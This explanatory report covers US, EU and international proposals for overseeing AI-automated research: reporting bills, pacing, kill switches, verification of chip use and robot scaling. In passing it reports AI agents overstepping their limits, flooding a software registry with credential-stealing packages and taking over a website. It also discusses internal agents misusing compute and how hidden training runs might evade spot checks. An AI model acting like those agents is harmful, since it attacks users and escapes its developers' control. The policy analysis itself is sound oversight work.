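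The AI Incident Reporting Act explicitly requires developers to report evidence that a model has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research and development of advanced AI, whether or not the public can use the model. The requirement applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety, which leaves the first judgement to the company. The model must also have shown the ability "when unprompted". Researchers normally tell a model what to work on, so a model that did most of a company's research by following instructions might never qualify. Perhaps the drafters only meant to exclude staged tests, in which case they should say so.

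The bill would also be more useful for giving a warning than for tracking progress. A company would file one report when it finds that a model has the ability, but it wouldn't have to say three months later how much faster its research has become.

The bill gives companies a reason to be candid. Nobody can use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments cannot use one to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Aviation has a similar arrangement that protects people who report their own mistakes. Officials could still use a report to respond to a threat to national security or public safety. But if the first solid evidence of an intelligence explosion arrived in one of these reports, lawyers would soon argue over whether the government's actions were a permitted response to a threat or prohibited regulation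 of the company.

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the AI Incident Reporting Act as referred to the same committee, with Moran as its only sponsor. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

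### What European law covers

OpenAI also reported the July breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's drafters had finished AI products in mind and added the rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. A break-in at a software company doesn't fit this definition well, since "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds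 companies or courts.

The Act is harder to apply to models that a company only uses itself. It generally covers models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to internal ones. The July breach also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this made it more natural to apply the Act to the breach, and that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. An incident that involved only internal models might never be reported to the AI Office. OpenAI did not report an episode in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

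A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over a website, and outside researchers found out before the company or the AI Office did. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI would amend California's law to require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

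An earlier proposal dealt with the same weakness from inside the company. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four minimum safeguards for the point at which AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over that work.
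2. They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.
4. They should secure their critical software against theft by outsiders and by their own staff.

Only the third is a disclosure rule, but it is of little use without the first two. A company that has lost track of how its AI agents trained the latest model can file an honest report that contains nothing useful. The proposal also ties disclosure to dangers that new capabilities create so, as under European law, a government would not learn how fast research is going until that speed had produced a recognisable risk.

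### What a quarterly report could reveal

Suppose a law required companies to report the automation figures on IFP's list, and one company sent a regulator the following numbers. They are invented, but each is a kind of figure IFP wants companies to share. "Effective compute" is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better software.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
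| Human research staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Growth in training compute | 1.25-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Share of experimental computing power spent on experiments AI designed | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that AI-designed work that a person reviewed | 80% | 35% |
| Lead of the best internal model over the best public one | 2 months | 5 months |

Dividing growth in effective compute by growth in training compute gives software's contribution, which is 1.6 / 1.25, or 1.28-fold, in the first quarter and 2.5 / 1.25, or twofold, in the second. The doubling time for software efficiency therefore fell from about eight months to three. Staff numbers did not change and training compute grew at the same rate as before, so more AI labour is the most likely explanation, although one lucky discovery could produce the same jump.

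Human oversight has changed even more. In the first quarter, AI-designed work used 30% of experimental computing and people had not reviewed 20% of it, so unreviewed AI-designed work used 6% of the total. In the second quarter, AI-designed work used 60% and people had not reviewed 65% of it, which raised the unreviewed share of the total to 39%.

The last row affects how much the regulator can learn from its own tests. If the public model is five months behind, it lacks all of the second quarter's 2.5-fold gain and two months of the first quarter's, worth another 1.37-fold, so the internal model is about 3.4 times ahead in effective compute. A regulator that tests only public models would be testing a much weaker model than the one the company uses for its research.

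These figures would justify a phone call, then a visit, and a close look at why review had fallen so far, though they wouldn't show that the company was doing anything dangerous. After several quarters, with an estimate of how much research labour the AI was supplying, officials could also start to estimate *r*, which determines whether the software feedback loop speeds up or dies out. The summaries in the FRONTIER Act might contain none of these figures. The same company could truthfully write in both quarters that it had assessed the catastrophic risks from internal use and found them low.

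### Secrets, rivals and missing measures

Companies will object that figures like these are trade secrets, and some are. A rival that learned how a company divides its computing power between types of training could avoid months of failed experiments. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but they must explain each redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. This compromise is reasonable for the regulator but less so for everyone else. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic suggest that the public version might contain little.

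The worry about foreign rivals is more serious for details of a recent breakthrough than for general science. IFP thinks most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general science well, so publishing it would barely change who is ahead. Sending breakthrough details only to the government avoids making them public, but it creates an office that holds every leading company's internal figures, which foreign intelligence services would try to obtain. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to officials who need the information, which helps only if the office is at least as secure as the companies. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking for totals and ratios, like those in the worked example, without collecting the methods behind them.

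As a design problem, the lack of measures worries me more than the other objections, because it applies even if the company is honest and the regulator is perfectly secure.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, calls for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare across companies, outside audits, and a rule that ties government purchasing to compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed each provision and found that these central requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Those methods would have to be developed before the requirements could work as intended.

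Self-improvement is also hard to measure. Even with METR's access to Anthropic, reasonable estimates of the acceleration there varied widely. Companies could also define terms to suit themselves. "Reviewed by a person", for example, might mean an afternoon's careful reading or a click on a button. The FRONTIER Act would let each licensed verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods, which might encourage better ones but would make companies hard to compare.

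This is a good argument against a statutory threshold such as "twice as fast as before", but a weaker one against reporting. Companies can report staff numbers, hours of chip time and release dates without a theory of intelligence, and a regulator that starts collecting them now will have a baseline when better measures arrive. If a company kept no record of how often people checked AI's work in 2026, nobody can reconstruct it later.

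### The fight over state law

A dispute over who gets to write these rules could decide what happens to all of them. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main provisions on advanced models as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which is known as preemption. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office said this would override a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data.

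Supporters of preemption want companies to answer to one set of rules instead of fifty. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for advanced AI but argued that it needed fixing. Safety groups attacked it immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum (Roll Call, 2026).

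The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. It lists no whistleblower protections, although the June draft had them and employees may be the first to know that a company's reports are misleading. A separate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide such protections if Congress passed it.

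The trade looks fairly good for incidents, since the federal definition is broader than California's, but worse for automated research. The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and the ban on new transparency duties would probably stop a state from requiring it. California began revising its incident rules within months of the July breach, and Congress may not move that fast. Possible remedies include adding the automation figures to the federal quarterly summaries or letting states legislate on anything the federal law leaves out.

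The Senate may reopen the question. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state AI laws. The bill would let the federal government block models as well as request information about them.

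## Proposals to ban, license or slow automated AI research

Some people at AI companies want a way to slow AI research down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. The company expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

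Anthropic could pause alone at any time, but it argued that this would mainly change which company led. A more useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company near the front benefits if everyone stops where they are. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the terms of a pause, but it hardly justifies giving up the option of pausing.

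### The employees' letter

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

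Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the full text and an early count of signatures. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so the count is better evidence of research leaders' views than of the average employee's.

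Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes these companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. So a company can stop briefly after a scare, but it's much harder to stay stopped while rivals continue.

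The companies could try to reach an agreement without the government. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Competition law might be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one difficulty.

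The employees' letter makes three claims and gives little evidence for any of them. IFP assessed all three. One claim is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP thinks the evidence supports this, but it is far less sure how much automation would speed up progress.

The letter also claims that automation would bring serious risks. IFP considers this plausible but hard to measure, and relies mostly on reasoning about how the harm could happen. New capabilities could arrive before defences against them. In biology, for example, attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders also need factories and equipment. Models could improve faster than the systems that monitor and control them. A company's internal models could also get so far ahead of everyone else's that the company gained great power over the economy, or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

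IFP says the case for building the option to pace AI research depends on what pacing means in practice, but warns that having no plan could be worse. If something went badly wrong, frightened politicians might adopt a blunt measure such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block harmless and valuable uses of AI.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter is far too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in the same way about its chance of collapsing. The soft wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on the size of the risk or when to act.

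### How pacing would work

IFP proposes a version of pacing that works as an if-then rule:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, works with companies and outside experts to identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm. They set a risk threshold for each.
2. As long as companies stay below the thresholds, they carry on as they are.
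3. If a company crosses a threshold, the government considers how to get it to move computing power and staff out of the risky research.
4. Some of those resources go to wider use of existing AI, such as serving more customers or building scientific tools. The rest go to making models safer or helping society withstand attacks, for example by fixing vulnerable software.
5. Better safety methods then allow more of the automated research to continue.

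The invented company in the earlier disclosure example used 39% of its experimental computing power for AI-designed work that nobody had reviewed. If it had 100,000 chips for experiments and a rule limited unreviewed work to 25,000, it would be 14,000 chips over the limit. It could use those chips to serve customers, give them to safety researchers, or have people review more of the work. The other 86,000 chips would carry on as before. IFP similarly expects that paced research might still improve AI much faster than research does today.

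Pacing costs a company less than stopping, because chips moved from research to serving customers still earn money. It is also easier to reverse, because the company can move those chips back to research in minutes. Regulators would therefore need to keep monitoring the company after it complied.

A slowdown may be most useful fairly late in AI development. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowdowns were pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, the commenter now thinks an extra six months could be decisive. That is a good reason to save a costly slowdown until AI can do a lot of useful safety work, but not to delay the preparations, which have to be ready by then.

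IFP mentions incentives but is vague about how the government would get a company to move its chips. It doesn't recommend committing to particular guidelines now, and it sees the planning itself as their main value. If a company crossed a threshold next year and refused to cooperate, officials might have a good plan but lack the legal power to carry it out.

### The bills compared

Several bills would create such powers. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu's office, 2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee.

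On September 3, Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a proposed ban on superintelligence. They unveiled the bill, which did not yet have a number, three weeks later. In late September, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC, but what the bill would ban depends on definitions that a summary doesn't settle.

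| | Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that recursively improves itself, or changes its own core goals, containment or shutdown controls | Superintelligence or signs of it; the pause covers advanced AI development generally | A serious incident, such as loss of control of a model |
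| Regulator | A new federal agency | A new cabinet-level department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Penalty | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
| Exit condition | Federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity | The pause ends once the department has rules and a review process; the ban is permanent | No general ban or pause; orders respond to particular incidents |

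Khanna's bill deals most directly with automated AI research. The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, regulate the advanced chips companies use, and place independent auditors inside every leading AI company. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

The Sanders-Casar bill is harsher. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new department would supervise removing dangerous capabilities and destroying any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause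 all AI systems.

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly addresses emergencies. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), such incidents include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes enough harm. The bill text in *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, also addresses the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the possible measures.

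The Act may not reach the models that matter most for automated research. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. If the revenue must come from the model itself, a model that a company uses only for its own research would not count, because it has no customers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could perhaps bring such models under the law, since Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says the agency would decide which companies, models and incidents are covered.

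The government has already stopped some models without a law written for the purpose. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. A dedicated law could give officials clearer authority and help companies predict when to expect an order.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would suit automated research poorly, because the worry there is often about what the next few models will be able to do. Even strong evidence that research had sped up tenfold might not prove that a particular catastrophe was imminent.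 Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

### Where a law could draw the line

A ban on self-improving AI needs a definition of self-improvement, and it's hard to write one that covers the dangerous cases without covering most of what AI companies do.

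Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, with people directing the work. On a loose reading of "recursive self-improvement", Claude is improving itself, because some of its code helps produce the next Claude. On that reading, Khanna's bill would ban the normal way of working at a leading AI company until the new agency approved it. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

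AI that chooses experiments is harder to classify. In the AI safety project where Anthropic's models far outperformed two human researchers, the models designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The computing power cost about $18,000, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Ordinary research is even more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A sensible researcher would therefore accept some suggestions and reject others, and an inspector would struggle to tell afterwards who had chosen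 the experiment. If the law required a person to choose, a company could pay somebody to approve whatever the model proposed.

AI that trains its successor without human help would be the easiest case to define, and Khanna's ban would clearly cover it. But a company could avoid a strict definition by leaving one small step to a person. A rule that covered only this case would also come too late to slow the acceleration leading up to it.

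The Sanders-Casar bill avoids some of this by defining superintelligence by what a system can do, but its low threshold creates a different problem. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The permanent ban, though aimed at a future technology, could therefore cover a product that customers were already using.

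The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Chatbots can already write convincing lies, and a coding agent that edits the software it runs inside is arguably modifying its own functions. The department would have to narrow these terms considerably, which would leave its officials to decide much of what the ban covers.

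Measurable quantities would make better triggers for restrictions than words like "self-improving". A regulator could measure how fast effective compute is growing, how long agents work without a human check, and how much computing power goes to experiments that nobody has reviewed. Companies would learn to keep any single figure under its limit, so the regulator should use several and be able to revise them without a new act of Congress. The figures would give officials and companies something specific to argue about, though they wouldn't show exactly when research becomes dangerous.

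### What an international limit would need

Countries that agreed to limit AI research would need to know where the others keep their chips and how they use them. IFP describes several ways to check how chips are used. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that indicate the type of work. Secure mechanisms inside the chips could confirm facts about how a company uses them without revealing its secrets. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the company declared. A trusted AI system could examine sensitive records, report whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

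Spot checks can detect a banned training run even when they cover only a small share of computing jobs. Suppose a company hides a banned run among its ordinary work by splitting it into 500 jobs, and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that they miss every banned job is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. If the run needs only 50 jobs, the chance rises to about 60%. If the company runs it in an undeclared data centre, spot checks elsewhere won't find it.

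Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. Anthropic warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the enormous amount of computing equipment involved also makes enforcement harder. But large data centres are hard to hide, since they need power lines, cooling equipment and many chips from a small number of suppliers.

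Automated research might be harder to check than a training run. An AI agent that designs experiments for its own developer uses chips in much the same way as an agent that writes software for a customer. Inspectors might infer from power meters that a building was running models instead of training them, but not whose work the models were doing. For that, they would need to see the tasks themselves, which companies and governments would be much less willing to share than power readings.

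None of these methods is ready. IFP says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop the tools and build a fully verifiable data centre, and a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest seems a sensible way to find weaknesses before a real treaty depends on the equipment. Without better tools, governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres, and "pacing" could in practice mean a pause.

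China would also have to take part. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the employees' letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. IFP recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also wants tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A larger lead would give the United States more time to slow down, but the controls could make China less willing to admit inspectors.

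Even within the United States, politicians disagree about international controls on AI. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

Britain wants to try a broader group, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. That list doesn't include a limit on the speed of research, but agreement on independent checks could make a later limit much easier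 to negotiate.

### Lost benefits, foreign rivals and regulatory power

Slowing AI research would delay its benefits. If faster research led to a cure for a disease, a year's delay would mean another year of deaths from it. The loss from a short slowdown might be smaller than this suggests, because society is still far from using everything that existing models can do. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could patch them. A slowdown would put more chips to work on uses like this. The loss from a permanent ban on superintelligence would be much greater, because it would give up whatever good a safe version could do.

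Foreign competition limits how long one country could slow down alone. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the lead would disappear in about eight months. If the American companies worked at half speed instead, it would last about sixteen. In practice it might last longer, because some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have fewer new outputs to copy.

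A lead of that size might be enough for a short pause after an accident, but probably not for the Sanders-Casar pause, which would last until a new regulator was running and had written its rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and its main rule on mortgage lending took effect two and a half years after that. Casar has told critics of a domestic pause that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

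Licensing would also give the regulator a lot of power. Under Khanna's bill, one agency would write the rules, grant the licences, receive the auditors' reports and regulate the chips. A president who controlled that agency could delay a company's licence for political reasons. Licensing could also favour large companies over small ones, because large companies can more easily afford auditors and insurance. IFP warns against creating a regulatory system that concentrates power in a few companies.

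Leaving automated research unregulated could concentrate power too, if one company's internal models pulled far ahead of everyone else's. One compromise would let the regulator order a short stop by itself but require a court to approve any extension. Officials could then act within hours in an emergency, and a company they had treated unfairly would soon get a hearing.

### Building government capacity first

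The approach called "Radical Optionality" is to build the government's capacity first, so that it can act forcefully later without committing to a limit now. Many of IFP's recommendations have the same aim. IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and a direct line to a senior official. Some of the staff would work inside AI companies. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a similar bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Under it, CAISI would track how well models can do AI research by themselves, and could ask companies how much work AI completes without human review.

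Congress would also benefit from more capacity. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while the Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act, so the subject already crosses the usual committee divisions. A proposed joint select committee, with members from both chambers, could consider all of it. The committee would be more useful if Congress also let it send a bill to the floor, though even that might not be enough. In 2011, Congress promised a fast vote on whatever a joint select committee on the deficit proposed, but the committee's members failed to agree on a proposal.

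Government expertise is worth building even if full automation never comes, because the same experts can test models for hacking and biological risks. Building it also avoids most of the drawbacks of a ban. But expertise doesn't give officials the power to stop anyone. If CAISI's staff inside a company saw research speeding up sharply and the company refused to slow down, Congress might have to pass a law during the emergency. It could instead pass a standby law now, with measurable thresholds, court review and an expiry date, that would have no effect unless a company crossed one of the thresholds.

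## How fast automated factories could multiply

AI research can speed up inside a data centre, but people still have to mine, make and assemble most of the things they use. Robots that could do any manual job would change this, because they could build more robots and the factories and mines that robots need. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how this could happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally tiny machines assemble products at the scale of molecules. They call their paper a rough research note, and many of its numbers are guesses.

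The industrial explosion would probably start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. A company that trains a good AI model can run millions of copies straight away, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots. There is also much less data on how people do physical work than on how they write or program.

### AI directing human workers

Before anyone builds a good general-purpose robot, AI could help people do more manual work. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch each job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains:

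- **Better workers (about 2×).** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI could bring others up to their level.
- **Better-run firms (about 3×).** The most productive firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers (about 2×).** Office workers could move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones.

These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

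That is probably too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts on a fully automated economy, uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management, which suggests a gain of about 17% from better-run firms. The two measures of productivity differ somewhat, but replacing the factor of 3 with 1.2 reduces the total to about 5. Well-run firms also tend to have better workers, so the first two factors partly count the same gain. And doubling the workers won't double output if they have to share the same machines.

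The first factor assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than everyone else, copying their methods could raise output much more. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study in which people three standard deviations above the median produced 25 times as much as the median person. But that study looked at researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A star singer sells so many records partly because listeners choose the same few singers, and coaching can't make everyone a star. Factory workers' productivity can vary less, because a packer, for example, can't work faster than the conveyor belt. A factor of 2 seems reasonable for them, though it could be too low for skilled trades.

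Whatever the size of this gain, it happens only once. Further growth needs more workers, which robots could provide.

### The first robot doubling

The robot doubling time is how long it takes a stock of robots and the factories behind it to produce an equal stock. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

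One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If they had produced only buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about 2.1 years. This estimate is too optimistic because wages make up roughly half the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than compensate. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

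The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as the average worker could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes the factory already exists. If a manufacturer that usually spreads the cost of a factory over ten years has to recover it in one, the factory adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then bring it back to about a year because cheap AI would replace expensive human planning and design.

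The two methods share assumptions about round-the-clock work and good AI management, so their agreement is only weak evidence. Both estimates are much faster than the present pace. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the stock would take about eight years to double.

The first doubling could also be faster than these estimates. Human workers would still help, and companies could convert existing factories to make robots before they had to build new ones. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high, without robots that could replace their human builders.

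### From one million robots to one billion

Going from one million robots to about one billion takes ten doublings, since 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. That growth would take ten years if each doubling took a year, or twenty months if each took two months.

Doublings could also get shorter as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots and the equipment used to make them cost half as much to produce, they can multiply twice as fast. For the economy as a whole, they put the cost reduction at one halving for every three doublings of production, which makes each doubling about 20% shorter than the last. For robots, they think halving the cost probably takes between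 one and five doublings.

| How doubling times change | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Always two months | 2 months | 2 months | 20 months |
| Halve every five doublings | 12 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| Fall by 20% each time | 12 months | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| Halve every time | 12 months | 17 hours | 2 years |

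If each doubling takes 20% less time, there are 32 million robots after about 3.4 years and a billion thirteen months later. Working three shifts, a billion robots could do roughly as much as three billion people.

The last row is absurd for physical machines, and the 20% row becomes doubtful well before the end, because its fifth doubling takes less than five months. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Companies could build many factories at once, so construction time isn't a strict minimum for doubling time. But the faster robots multiply, the more growth companies lose while money and materials sit in unfinished buildings. If doublings never took less than six months, reaching a billion robots would take about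 six years instead of four and a half.

### Manufacturing at the molecular scale

Smaller things are generally faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar think this could eventually lead to nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of products. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage "atomically precise manufacturing". This stage is much more speculative than the first two, since nobody has built such a factory or knows what one would cost.

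The main evidence that such fast growth is possible comes from biology. Some bacteria double in hours. A pair of fruit flies in ideal conditions could produce about 200 adults in eight days, doubling in a little over a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could eventually double.

Fruit flies show that complicated physical things can copy themselves in days when the right materials are already around them. They don't prove that an industrial system could double that fast. Laboratory flies eat food that somebody else has prepared, and they don't have to make steel, power lines or computer chips. Binder points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Living things don't establish a limit either. Evolution had to produce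 animals that could find food, fight disease and avoid predators, so engineers with different aims might find faster designs.

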